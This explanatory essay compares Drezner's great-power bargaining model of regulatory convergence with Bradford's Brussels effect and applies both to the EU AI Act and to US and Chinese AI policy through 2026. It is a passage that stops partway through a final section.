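# Drezner's great-power model of regulatory convergence and the spread of the EU AI Act

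## What does Drezner's model say, and how does it work?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Many of the companies it covers are American or Chinese, so whether it stays a regional law or becomes a world standard matters far outside Europe. Two theories of international regulation lead to different answers. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that strict EU rules can spread through markets even when other large powers reject them. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that rules become global only when the governments of the largest markets agree on them. Drezner's theory, the older of the two, centres on a simple game-theory model.

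The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or rates people's credit, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and check the system against the law's requirements before selling it. The duty for chatbots and deepfakes is lighter. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine or with synthetic content. Most other AI software faces few or no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which are large models that can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for other products. Their developers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for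 severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A company based outside the EU, for example in California or Shenzhen, must comply if it offers its system or model in the EU, and in some cases even if only the system's output reaches users there.

### The views Drezner argued against

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many scholars believed that globalization was weakening the state. Drezner, who summarised his book in an essay for the online forum Cato Unbound, singled out two versions of this belief. In the first, the "race to the bottom", investors can move their money anywhere, so they leave countries where strict labour or environmental rules lower their returns for countries with laxer ones. Governments that fear for their tax base then loosen their own rules, until every country ends up at the lowest common denominator. In the second, networks of activists and non-governmental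 organisations (NGOs) supposedly grow too influential for any government to ignore.

Drezner objects that such theories cannot explain why convergence varies from field to field. Globalization puts the same pressure on every field of regulation, so if it were enough to make national rules converge, they should have converged everywhere. They had barely done so in data privacy, stem cell research, global warming and genetically modified food. Drezner therefore looked for a cause that does vary across fields, and settled on the interests of the governments with the largest markets.

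### Market size and the cost of changing the rules

A great power, in Drezner's sense, is a jurisdiction whose internal market is large enough to make it a rule-maker, regardless of its military strength. In 2007 only the United States and the EU qualified; Jonathan Bach (2007), reviewing *All Politics Is Global* for *Ethics & International Affairs*, put each market at more than $10 trillion and their joint share of world imports at 41 percent. Market size gives these powers influence because companies need access to their markets. Companies also dislike following several sets of rules at once, so they tend to adopt the preferences of their largest customer and carry its rules abroad.

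With two such markets, the outcome depends on bargaining between their governments. In *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, Drezner (2022) restated this bargain as a coordination game called the "battle of the sexes", in which a couple want to holiday together but one prefers the beach and the other the mountains. Each would rather give way than travel alone, but would most like the other to give way. Similarly, common standards help trade, but every government wants its existing rules to become the common ones. Each therefore has a reason to legislate early, and if several do so, they may end up with no common rules.

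Drezner's main addition to the textbook game is adjustment costs, the economic and political costs to a government of changing its rules to match another standard. Drezner points out that the game's assumption that any agreement is better than none often fails, and gives electrical sockets as an example. Every traveller would gain from a single plug, but countries built their grids before the era of globalization, and rewiring a country would cost far more than the adapters travellers now buy.

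As an example with invented numbers, suppose that coordination is worth 10 to each of two powers, A and B, and that failing to agree is worth 0. Whichever power adopts the other's standard bears its own adjustment cost.

| Cost of adjusting | Both use A's standard | Both use B's standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for each | A gets 10, B gets 6 | A gets 6, B gets 10 | Either standard can prevail |
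| 15 for each | A gets 10, B gets −5 | A gets −5, B gets 10 | Each keeps its own rules, and both get 0 |
| 15 for A, 4 for B | A gets 10, B gets 6 | A gets −5, B gets 10 | B adopts A's standard |

A power adopts another's standard only if coordination is worth more to it than the cost of adjusting. When adjustment costs are low for both powers, they still disagree over whose standard to use, but each prefers either standard to no agreement. When costs are high for both, there is no "bargaining core", Drezner's term for the standards that would leave each power better off than no agreement. When costs are uneven, the power with the more rigid domestic politics gets the standard it wants, because it alone can credibly refuse to change.

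The deadlock at 15 occurs only if the two sides can neither compromise nor compensate each other. If a standard halfway between the two cost each side 7.5, both would come out 2.5 ahead and should accept it. A could also pay B 6 to adopt A's rules, which would leave A with 4 and B with 1. Real negotiators make such trades, usually by linking one issue to another. So a wide gap between two sets of rules does not by itself prove that agreement is impossible. Someone who applies the model has to show that the halfway options are nearly as costly as adopting the other side's rules, or that neither side has anything suitable to offer in return.

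Drezner explains high adjustment costs using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining and lobbying). A business that can move abroad or switch to another line of business may do so when the rules turn against it. People and firms that can't leave, such as farmers, put their effort into politics instead, and a government that wants to change the rules loses support. Drezner therefore expects coordination to be hardest in the regulation of land, labour and consumer products. Drezner (2007) concludes in *Bringing the Great Powers Back In* that the least globalized parts of a great power's economy do most to shape what it wants from the rest of the world. Globalization raises the 10 in the example, because more trade makes common rules more valuable, but it has little effect on the 4 or the 15.

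Small states have more to gain from adjusting. Suppose that matching a great power's rules is worth 20 to a small exporting country, whose companies need the large market, while matching the small country's rules is worth 1 to the great power. Suppose also that adjusting costs either of them 15, the same figure that kept two equal powers from converging. The small country gains 5 by adopting the great power's rules, while the great power would lose 14 by adopting the small country's. The small country therefore adjusts, even if its farmers or manufacturers object as strongly as those elsewhere. If the great powers disagree, each has a reason to recruit as many smaller countries as it can, since a standard becomes more valuable as more countries use it. Drezner (2005), in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition*, concluded that disagreement among great powers still brings a good deal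 of convergence, but around more than one standard.

International organisations and activists have a smaller part in this account. Poor countries can block a proposal in a body where every member has a vote, and NGOs can force a topic onto the agenda. Drezner acknowledges both but says they change the process and seldom the result, because the great powers can move the issue to another body, a tactic political scientists call forum-shopping. When the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, looked like an awkward place to manage the internet's addresses, Washington and Brussels turned to a new private body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN).

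### Four possible outcomes

In Drezner's model, the kind of global rules an issue gets depends on whether the great powers agree with one another and how far other states' interests diverge from theirs.

| | Other states' interests are close to a great power's | Other states' interests are far from the great powers' |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonized standards: most states go along | Club standards: a limited-membership body sets the rules and presses the rest to comply |
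| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: each power gathers allies behind its own rules | Sham standards: global rules exist on paper but change nothing |

Drezner calls agreement among the great powers on the content of a standard a great-power concert. He describes a concert as a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance, meaning that rules work everywhere if, and only if, the great powers agree on their content. This bold claim is useful because a single clear case of effective worldwide rules without a concert would refute it. Kal Raustiala, a law professor at UCLA who discussed the book in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), describes sham standards as so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. Governments sign them to satisfy a domestic audience, or to avoid being seen to refuse.

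Drezner tested the scheme on four fields. Genetically modified crops, on which the US and the EU never agreed, are the example of rival standards. The other three illustrate the remaining outcomes and some of the difficulties.

Drezner's model explains why the US and the EU agreed on some internet rules but not others. He held that both had much to gain from common technical protocols, the shared formats that let computers exchange data, and little to change at home. They therefore reached effective common rules and left private bodies to run them. On content, their laws and traditions about what people may say differed sharply. Drezner found no bargaining core there, and predicted that countries would block what they disliked at their own borders while agreeing on empty principles at the global level. The contrast strongly supports the model because the technology, period and governments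 are the same in both cases, while the difficulty of changing domestic rules differs.

In finance, the great powers agreed on standards that much of the rest of the world resisted. After the financial crises of the 1990s, both the US and the EU wanted stricter rules for banks and markets, but developing countries faced high costs in meeting them. The great powers worked around this resistance through clubs, above all the Financial Stability Forum, a small body dominated by rich countries. *Regime Proliferation and World Politics* (Drezner 2007) describes a similar process for the rules against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, a club that grew out of a 1989 G-7 summit, wrote forty recommendations, and the Financial Stability Forum endorsed them. Neither club was based on a treaty. The International Monetary Fund, to which nearly every country belongs, then checked whether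 its members complied. Banks in the rich countries were not keen on strict rules either but got them anyway, which illustrates that an industry's opposition raises adjustment costs only to the extent that it becomes effective political pressure.

Drug patents are the hardest case for Drezner. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to protect patents, including those on medicines. During the AIDS crisis, NGOs and developing countries campaigned for the right to make or buy cheap copies. The US and the EU wanted at most a narrow exception for epidemics in poor countries, but they lost at the WTO's meeting in Doha in November 2001. The Doha Declaration affirmed in broad terms that members may act to protect public health. When the great powers are on one side and most of the world is on the other, as they were here, Drezner's model predicts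 a club standard on the great powers' terms.

Drezner explains the defeat by its timing. Two months after the attacks of September 11, and two years after an earlier WTO meeting in Seattle had collapsed, Washington badly wanted to launch a new round of trade talks. Developing countries made clear that there would be no round without a concession on medicines. (Their agreement to the talks was the kind of compensation that can break a deadlock in the numerical example, though there the compensation is money.) Once the pressure had passed, the US and the EU took the issue elsewhere by writing stricter patent terms, often called "TRIPS-plus", into trade agreements with individual countries. The American agreements barred makers of generic drugs from relying on the original manufacturer's test data for a period of years. By 2006 the charity Oxfam was complaining that every such agreement, signed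 or under negotiation, disregarded the Declaration. Drezner concedes that the great powers did not get everything they wanted, and would have preferred no Declaration at all.

Ann Florini, then at the National University of Singapore, read the same events differently in the exchange collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Under public pressure, the drug companies dropped their lawsuit against South Africa, Glaxo gave a South African generics maker the rights to its AIDS medicines, and Merck offered developing countries deep discounts. Florini argued that the campaign had regulated the companies directly, whatever the trade agreements said. Drezner answered that voluntary codes let companies pick the standards they like and would usually be a poor substitute for agreement among the great powers. Both can be right, because Drezner's evidence concerns the formal rules and Florini's concerns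 how companies behaved. A theory that explains the rules well may still miss much of that behavior.

### Objections from Mueller and Bach

The most detailed criticism of the book came from Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar then at Syracuse University who writes for the Internet Governance Project's blog. Mueller thought well of the model in general and guessed that it works 75 to 80 percent of the time, but he argued that it fails for the internet, one of Drezner's own cases.

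Mueller's main example is TCP/IP, the set of protocols the internet runs on. Drezner attributed its success to agreement between the US and Europe, but according to Mueller there was no such agreement. European governments opposed TCP/IP, and the American government was split, with the Commerce Department promoting a competing standard called OSI. Engineers in universities and private companies built TCP/IP, it worked better, and it spread because each new user made it more valuable to the next. On Drezner's grid, such a disagreement should have led to rival standards, but the world adopted a single one.

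ICANN raises a similar problem. Mueller describes it as an American initiative that Europe accepted after minor concessions, and the later split supports this description. *US unilateral control of ICANN backfires in WSIS* (Mueller, 2005) reported that at talks in Geneva before a UN summit on the information society, the EU had broken with Washington and sided with Brazil, China, Iran and others in favour of an intergovernmental council. The two great powers were openly in dispute and each had potential allies, yet the EU never built a rival system of internet addresses. Mueller's explanation is that history had ruled this out, because by then splitting the network would have destroyed more value than any government was willing to lose.

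Drezner replied in *Is the EU Special?* (Drezner 2007), but did not address either case, joking that one of his maxims was never to debate internet governance with Mueller. Mueller had asked how a theory about states could count the EU, which is not a state, as a great power. Drezner called the EU a unique exception that took decades to build and that no other region was close to copying. Mueller had also argued that activists can exercise political voice across borders. Drezner replied that governments respond when voice signals economic as well as political costs, and that NGOs seldom have as much at stake as drug companies or agribusiness.

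A defender of the model could go further than Drezner did on ICANN and argue that, if the benefits of a single address system far outweighed the drawbacks of American oversight for the EU, then the EU was in the position of power B in the uneven case and gave way as the game predicts. However, that defence takes the existing network as given, although engineers and early users had done much to create it while governments were still arguing. It also reclassifies an apparent disagreement as agreement once the outcome is known. If Mueller's history is right, TCP/IP is even harder to reconcile with the model, because it became a common standard before the great powers had agreed on anything. That would suggest a limit to Drezner's claim that great-power agreement is necessary, since a technology may become universal without it when everyone benefits from using the same version and it spreads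 before governments have laws to defend.

Bach criticizes how little evidence Drezner has. Drezner studies only four fields, and when he wrote, the world had had exactly two regulatory great powers for only twenty or thirty years, too short a time for large statistical tests. The cases were also still unfolding, so another scholar might fairly code their outcomes differently. Bach notes that Drezner admits the model's main limits. These limits most weaken the claim that agreement among the great powers is "sufficient" for effective rules, because a handful of successes cannot show that such agreement always produces them.

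### What happens when there are more great powers

The book's supporters and critics both expected the two-power world to end. Florini objected that, seen from Singapore, the rise of Asia was the dominant fact, and that China and India would soon be making rules instead of taking them. In Cato Unbound, Drezner accepted this premise but drew a gloomy conclusion, that with more great powers, more governments would have to agree to global rules. By 2022 he counted China as a great power and wrote that no truly global economic rules were possible without its consent.

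The numerical example shows why. Two powers can share a standard if one of them is willing to adjust, but three powers need two willing to adjust, and four need three. In the uneven case, A faces a cost of 15 and B a cost of 4. If a power C that also faces 15 is added, B will still move but A and C will not, so B can only choose which of them to join. Drezner also expected the costs to rise. In a later post for Cato Unbound, he observed that trade was reaching into medicine, education, law and other services that professions and state-run institutions had long organised in their own way, and that more great powers would also create more organisations to shop among. Some of that competition might improve the organisations. But where a problem needs everyone's cooperation, or where the costs of adjusting are too high, Drezner thought it more likely that a growing number of overlapping rules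 would weaken them all.

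## Where do Drezner and Bradford disagree?

In Bradford's theory, companies carry a rule abroad, so it can become global without agreement between governments, and a growing number of great powers need not prevent this. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that EU rules on competition, privacy, health and the environment spread this way without treaties, and that other states and international organisations can do little about it. Bradford (2014) contrasted the theory with Drezner's in a shorter version, *Exporting Standards*.

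### Bradford's five conditions

The EU's market must be so large that foreign companies cannot afford to leave it. Its size matters more to companies that sell more there. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so they could ignore an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals, while Japanese and Korean carmakers had many European customers and adapted to it.

The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish or shut out companies that break them. It has little such capacity in corporate taxation, for example, where the member states have kept control.

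In Bradford's theory, a jurisdiction must also prefer strict rules. Until the 1980s, American consumer and environmental rules were often stricter than European ones, and European companies adapted to them. Bradford attributes the later reversal to Europeans' greater aversion to risk. The political scientist Alasdair Young (2023), in *The transatlantic regulatory relationship*, doubts that any such general difference exists. The EU is stricter on chemicals and genetically modified crops, the US is stricter on fine particles in the air, and American policy shifts with the party in power. If Young is right, anyone who applies Bradford's theory has to check for a preference for strictness rule by rule.

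The people or things the EU regulates must be unable to move away. EU consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow EU rules. Capital is more mobile, so a heavy EU tax on financial transactions might send trading to another continent.

These four conditions let the EU control what foreign companies do in Europe. Its rules spread further only if the fifth condition, non-divisibility, also holds, meaning that a company cannot legally, technically or profitably keep different versions for different markets. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the whole deal ended, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. According to Bradford, Google changed how it handled data worldwide because it found it hard to isolate the data it collected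 in Europe. More often the reason is cost. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals law, wherever it was sold. By contrast, companies can easily pay different wages in different countries, so European labour law does not spread in this way.

A company might decide where to sell a product that meets EU rules by comparing costs and earnings, without any government outside the EU taking part in the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it earns 100 in the EU and must spend 20 to develop a version that meets the rules. Selling that version everywhere would cost another 10 for more expensive materials, while keeping a second version for other markets would cost 15, so the company sells the EU version everywhere. If new production methods cut the cost of a second version to 5, it would sell the EU version only in the EU. If meeting the EU's rules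 cost 120, it would leave the EU market.

Bradford calls the worldwide use of the EU version the de facto Brussels effect. It can lead to a de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. An exporter that has already paid to meet the EU's rules has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, which would raise the costs of rivals that sell only there but not its own. Those rivals have just as good a reason to lobby against the rules.

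Young adds that the result depends on how strong the opposition is, whether other groups want the change and how many politicians or institutions can block it. California and many countries have adopted EU-style rules, but the US as a whole largely has not. Governments may also copy the EU without any such lobbying. Interviewed in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) mentioned the EU's technical assistance and the precision of its laws, which make them easier to copy for countries with few experts of their own. A foreign law that resembles an EU law is therefore weak evidence that companies adopted the EU's rules first.

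### Can rules converge while the great powers disagree?

Bradford reads Drezner as expecting great powers that disagree to produce rival standards. Each side would then gather allies until one of them might have enough to make the other switch. Bradford argues that companies can converge on one standard while the powers still disagree. Where the five conditions hold, rival standards between two equal powers "fail to materialize" and the stricter regulator wins.

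Like Bradford, Drezner expects a good deal of convergence in the 2005 article that Bradford cites, so the contrast between them is slightly overstated. They disagree about whether most of the world will adopt one set of rules or several, and whether the strictest rules or those with the most allies will prevail.

Bradford's answer applies only when meeting the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one. For example, a company that meets a strict limit on a toxic chemical also meets a looser one, so it can satisfy both regulators with one product. But in Drezner's example of electrical sockets, a European plug does not fit an American socket. Young notes that American and European car safety rules are also incompatible in places, or even contradictory. In such cases, a company cannot satisfy both regulators by following the stricter rule, and Drezner's coordination game describes the situation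 better. Where one power is stricter on some points and another power on others, Bradford expects companies to follow the strictest rule on each point, but this works only if no two requirements conflict.

Strictness also fails to predict which rules spread in one of Bradford's own examples. China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's, yet Western companies do not apply them worldwide. Bradford explains that these companies prefer to be associated with values their customers accept. This is plausible, but it adds a condition to the theory, since a strict rule from a large market must also look legitimate to people elsewhere. China has also kept out many foreign platforms, so they have less reason to follow its rules.

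Drezner has since incorporated the Brussels effect into his model. In his later work on online platforms, he says it can occur when a single market dominates and its government wants high standards. If that government preferred light regulation, the result could be a race to the bottom instead. When no market dominates, governments have to bargain. This is only a limited concession to Bradford, because her claim is about powers of roughly equal size. *Exporting Standards* puts the EU's economy at about $17 trillion and the US economy at over $15 trillion. By Drezner's account, two such markets should end up bargaining.

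One way to reconcile the two views is to measure dominance separately in each field. Newman and Posner, in *Putting the EU in Its Place*, argue that a power's regulatory capacity matters only relative to that of other powers. The US has a large cosmetics market, for instance, but its regulators have little authority over it and so little influence on rules elsewhere. In internet privacy, the EU gained influence partly because the US had no comparable regulator. On this view, the EU can be the only great power in a field even if the American market is just as big.

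That would let Drezner's model cover many of Bradford's examples, but it could also make the model impossible to refute. Whenever an EU rule spread, a supporter could say that the EU must have been dominant in that field. To avoid this, a researcher would have to establish which powers have laws and working regulators in the field before looking at whose rules spread.

### Genetically modified crops

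Drezner and Bradford both discuss genetically modified crops but come to different conclusions. According to *Biopolitics in the EU and the U.S*, the American government decided that these crops were no different from those bred by older methods and passed no new laws for them. The EU took a precautionary approach and approves each variety separately, often slowly.

In Cato Unbound, Drezner called the result an "uneasy stalemate". The US dominated production and Europe kept tightening its rules, but neither government changed what the other wanted, and the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules. Adjustment costs were high because farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups could not easily exit.

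Bradford looks at farms instead of governments. American farmers find it hard to grow one crop for Europe and another for everyone else, because pollen drifts between fields and keeping the harvests apart takes separate equipment, storage and shipping containers, as well as a way to trace each crop from the farm to the consumer. Some farmers have therefore decided to grow only EU-approved varieties, wherever they sell them.

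Drezner explains why the two governments did not move and why exporters elsewhere had to choose between them, but he leaves out the change in what some American farmers planted. Bradford explains that change but doesn't say how many farmers made it. These farmers still grow GM crops and avoid only the varieties that Europe has not cleared, so they have not taken up European farming. Bradford's path from compliance to lobbying also seems to have failed here, since Washington challenged EU law at the WTO instead of copying it. Newman and Posner count GM crops among the EU's failures because the EU had clear goals and a large market but could not get its way globally.

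Other evidence fits neither account well. *The limits of regulatory convergence*, a study of Mexico, China and South Africa, found that all three felt strong international pressure but responded in distinctive ways, which complicates Drezner's picture of two camps. In the US, the European dispute had some effect on policy. Young argued in *Political Transfer and “Trading Up”?* (2003) that public concern had spread across the Atlantic and mobilised people in the US, and that this can change policy even if no domestic company has adopted the foreign standard. Bradford's mechanism starts with companies, so it would not explain such a change, and Drezner gives activists little influence over results.

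### Companies' conduct and governments' rules

Much of the disagreement over GM crops comes from whose adjustment costs each author counts. In Drezner's model a government bears them, whereas Bradford mostly means what a company spends on redesigning products, obtaining licences and proving that it complies. If Congress changes no law, it bears no adjustment cost, even though a farmer may face a high one. Both authors can therefore be right, since American law can stay the same while some American farmers follow European law.

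Drezner's own categories depend on conduct. One can recognise a sham standard, for example, only by looking at what companies and people do. If conduct can show that a treaty is a sham, it should also be able to show that a rule works without a treaty. A rule that companies follow worldwide while the great powers still dispute it would therefore count against Drezner, even if no other government copied it.

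REACH comes close to being such a case. It covers about 30,000 chemicals, and the American government tried hard to block it. Yet Dow and several large cosmetics makers adapted their global production to it, and Estée Lauder uses a single safety standard for 95 percent of its production. But these companies all have large sales in Europe. An American manufacturer that sells only at home can ignore REACH and undercut those that follow it. So REACH counts against Drezner only to the extent that exporters make up most of the industry, which Bradford's examples of individual companies do not establish.

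Drezner's theory has a weak point too. He expects great powers that disagree over standards to compete for allies, but Young finds that the US and the EU rarely do. The European Commission talks of exporting rules through trade agreements but has seldom tried to, except with neighbours that want to join the EU or have close ties to it. The US does not actively export its product rules either. The competition that does occur comes mostly from companies' decisions, which is closer to Bradford's view. In data privacy, though, the Commission assesses whether other countries' laws protect personal data as well as EU law does, and countries that pass can receive data from Europe more easily. This gives governments a reason to change their laws regardless of what their companies want.

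### Can other governments resist?

Bradford's theory also assumes that foreign governments can do little to resist. When an EU rule threatens to shut out American products, Bradford sees four options for the US government: adopt the rule, press the EU to change it, negotiate a common standard or do nothing. Setting stricter rules than the EU's makes no sense for a government that already finds the EU's too strict. Sanctions may start a trade war, and many would break WTO law. A complaint to the WTO can at best win permission to retaliate, and much of privacy and competition policy falls outside WTO rules.

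The dispute over hormone-treated beef supports part of this. The US won its case at the WTO and imposed tariffs, but, as Young recounts, the EU changed only the form of its ban. The US eventually settled for a quota that let American producers sell hormone-free beef in Europe. The EU kept its rule at home, but the rule did not become global because ranchers could raise some cattle without hormones for Europe and keep giving hormones to the rest. Bradford's evidence on resistance mostly concerns whether others can make the EU drop a rule, not whether they can stop it from spreading.

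Foreign governments sometimes care enough about an EU rule to make it costly for the EU. Bradford cites the EU's decision to make foreign airlines buy emission permits for the whole of any flight to or from Europe, including the part over other countries and the open sea. Foreign governments objected, and there were threats to buy Boeing aircraft instead of Airbus. In 2013 the EU suspended the requirement for flights to and from other continents. The rule met Bradford's condition of non-divisibility almost perfectly, since an airline can't fly only the European part of a route to London, but it failed because of this foreign opposition.

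A government can also make an EU rule harder to follow elsewhere without trying to change the rule itself. Young describes airlines and technology platforms caught between American security services that demanded information and EU law that protected their customers' privacy. If a large market forbids what the EU requires, a company has to keep two versions or give up one of the markets, however much a single standard would save. Bradford's four options don't include this one, which lets disagreement among great powers influence companies in a way her theory otherwise rules out.

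Bradford's judgement that retaliation costs too much also depends on who governs. In *The Death of the Brussels Effect*, Zuleeg (2025) thought the US change of course was ending an effect already in decline. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) stressed that Europe remains important as the world's largest importer of digital services.

The two theories differ most clearly where the great powers openly disagree and all five of Bradford's conditions hold. The table lists observations that would favour each theory and observations that fit both.

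| Observation | Which theory it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most companies in an industry follow an EU rule worldwide while another great power opposes it | Bradford's | The rule changes conduct without a great-power concert |
| Another great power copies an EU rule because its exporters lobbied for it, despite strong opposition at home | Bradford's | Companies' compliance has overcome high adjustment costs |
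| Companies give up a cheaper single version because another great power forbids or punishes it | Drezner's | Disagreement among governments outweighs the savings |
| Smaller countries divide between EU rules and a rival's, and companies follow the local rules in each | Drezner's, if separate versions are costly | Bradford would expect companies to use the stricter rule everywhere |
| An EU rule spreads only after the EU has changed it to suit another great power | Drezner's | Agreement comes first and convergence follows |
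| A small country that exports heavily to the EU copies its rules | Both | Drezner expects small states to adjust, and Bradford expects their exporters to want it |
| Companies keep separate versions of a product that is cheap to divide | Both | Drezner allows for rival standards, and Bradford's fifth condition does not hold |

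## What does the model predict for AI rules?

Neither Drezner's book nor his later chapter on online platforms covers AI rules, so any prediction about them is an inference from his model. The model suggests that the US, the EU and China will be able to share technical standards, that their agreements on speech and civil rights will be empty, and that they will compete for allies over chips and AI models. It gives no clear prediction about the risk of losing control of AI, which all three may want to prevent.

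### Is market size still the right measure of power?

The US, the EU and China are the three great powers in AI under Drezner's definition. The EU qualifies because companies want to sell to its customers. But the leading models and chips come from elsewhere, and a government that can withhold them has power that market size does not measure.

The US has used this power more than once. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into tiers. It prohibited exports of advanced chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable closed models to countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025, but in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic (Brennan Center, 2026). According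 to Lawfare, the model returned on 1 July.

Such a threat can break the deadlock in the earlier numerical example, where each power preferred no agreement, worth 0, to adopting the other's standard, worth −5. Suppose A can also withhold chips from B, which would lower B's payoff by 12. Without an agreement B now gets −12, so it would rather adopt A's standard and get −5, even though its market is as large as A's and its politics are as rigid. The threat works only if B believes it, and B has reason to doubt it because A would lose sales by carrying it out. B might also find another supplier.

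A forecast for AI therefore has to include control of supplies as well as access to customers. The EU has some control of supplies, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It also has customers to offer, but companies can do without them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe.

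### The United States

American federal policy combines hostility to general AI regulation with growing control over the most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, rejects "overly burdensome regulation". It also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

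Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the framework is voluntary "in name only", and the administration reportedly finalised it in August but did not publish it. Just Security (2026) describes the June order as part of a wider habit of governing through executive discretion and control over goods, funds and information. For Drezner's model, the secrecy matters as much as the compulsion, because other governments cannot adopt an unpublished standard.

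The federal government is also trying to stop American states from making their own AI rules. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes an order that gave the Commerce Department until March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In Congress, a bipartisan House draft would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would override them too, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If the Senate draft passed, US rules would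 move closer to the EU's on the most capable models and further from them on discrimination.

The Trump administration has threatened the EU and others over their digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump wrote on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory would face extra tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips. That December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, as possible targets of retaliation. The complaints were mainly about taxes and rules for large platforms, not the AI Act.

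The US also wants other countries to follow its approach to AI. The White House's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, seeks worldwide adoption of American AI and American "governance models". This is a change, since Young found that the US does not actively export its product rules. It fits Drezner's model, in which rival powers gather allies.

### China

China's rules protect the Communist Party's control over public speech. Its *Interim Measures* on generative AI, in force since 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Providers of services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not cover services that Chinese companies offer only abroad, so Beijing can keep these rules without asking other countries to adopt them. Since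 September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, some visible and some hidden in the file.

In October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already released as open source and does not cover access through websites and apps. The controls would therefore give China the legal power to withhold technology, while its companies could still supply most foreign users.

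Drezner attributes high adjustment costs to lobbying by those who cannot leave, an explanation that fits China poorly. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a 2025 review essay, the law professor Aziz Huq describes influence in China as flowing only from the party to the companies. Looser speech rules would bring high adjustment costs mainly because they would endanger the party.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank paper that Amazon and Microsoft supported, argues that American federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model as Washington extends its influence over the whole AI industry. The resemblance does not make a common standard more likely, because each government is steering its companies to beat the other's.

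### The EU and the Digital Omnibus

The EU has loosened the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) sets out the main changes.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
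|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Duties apply from 2 August 2026 | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Duties apply from 2 August 2027 | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Full high-risk rules | Separate rules under machinery law |
| Watermarks on synthetic content | Required from 2 August 2026 | Systems already on sale by then have until 2 December 2026 |
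| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI Office, the Commission's supervisor | Supervises general-purpose models | Also supervises some systems built on them and AI in very large platforms |

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices, including this one.

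Most of the high-risk duties remain in substance but apply later. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". White & Case likewise tells businesses that the extra time does not materially reduce the work.

The Omnibus's recitals describe the burden of complying with the EU's own rules, not of matching another power's, so the regulation is not proof that the EU's adjustment costs are rising. The burden was "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. If European companies find the Act burdensome, the EU's adjustment costs of moving to looser rules are lower. The delay also makes looser rules easier to accept, because companies that have not yet paid to comply have no investment to protect, and so have less reason to defend the Act or lobby for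 similar laws abroad.

There are limits to how far the EU will weaken the AI Act. Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release, the main provisions remain. Postponing duties was politically easy, but repealing them would be much harder.

American pressure may have played some part in the changes, but their content suggests that European interests mostly drove them. The Omnibus left in place the duties of general-purpose model developers, many of them American, and gave the developers' supervisor more power. Makers of machinery, an important European industry, got their separate rules.

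### Do Drezner's reasons for expecting sham rules apply to AI?

Drezner had earlier predicted sham rules for internet content. In 2022 he extended that prediction to online platforms, and expected no substantive global rules for a generation. Some of his reasons apply to AI more than others do.

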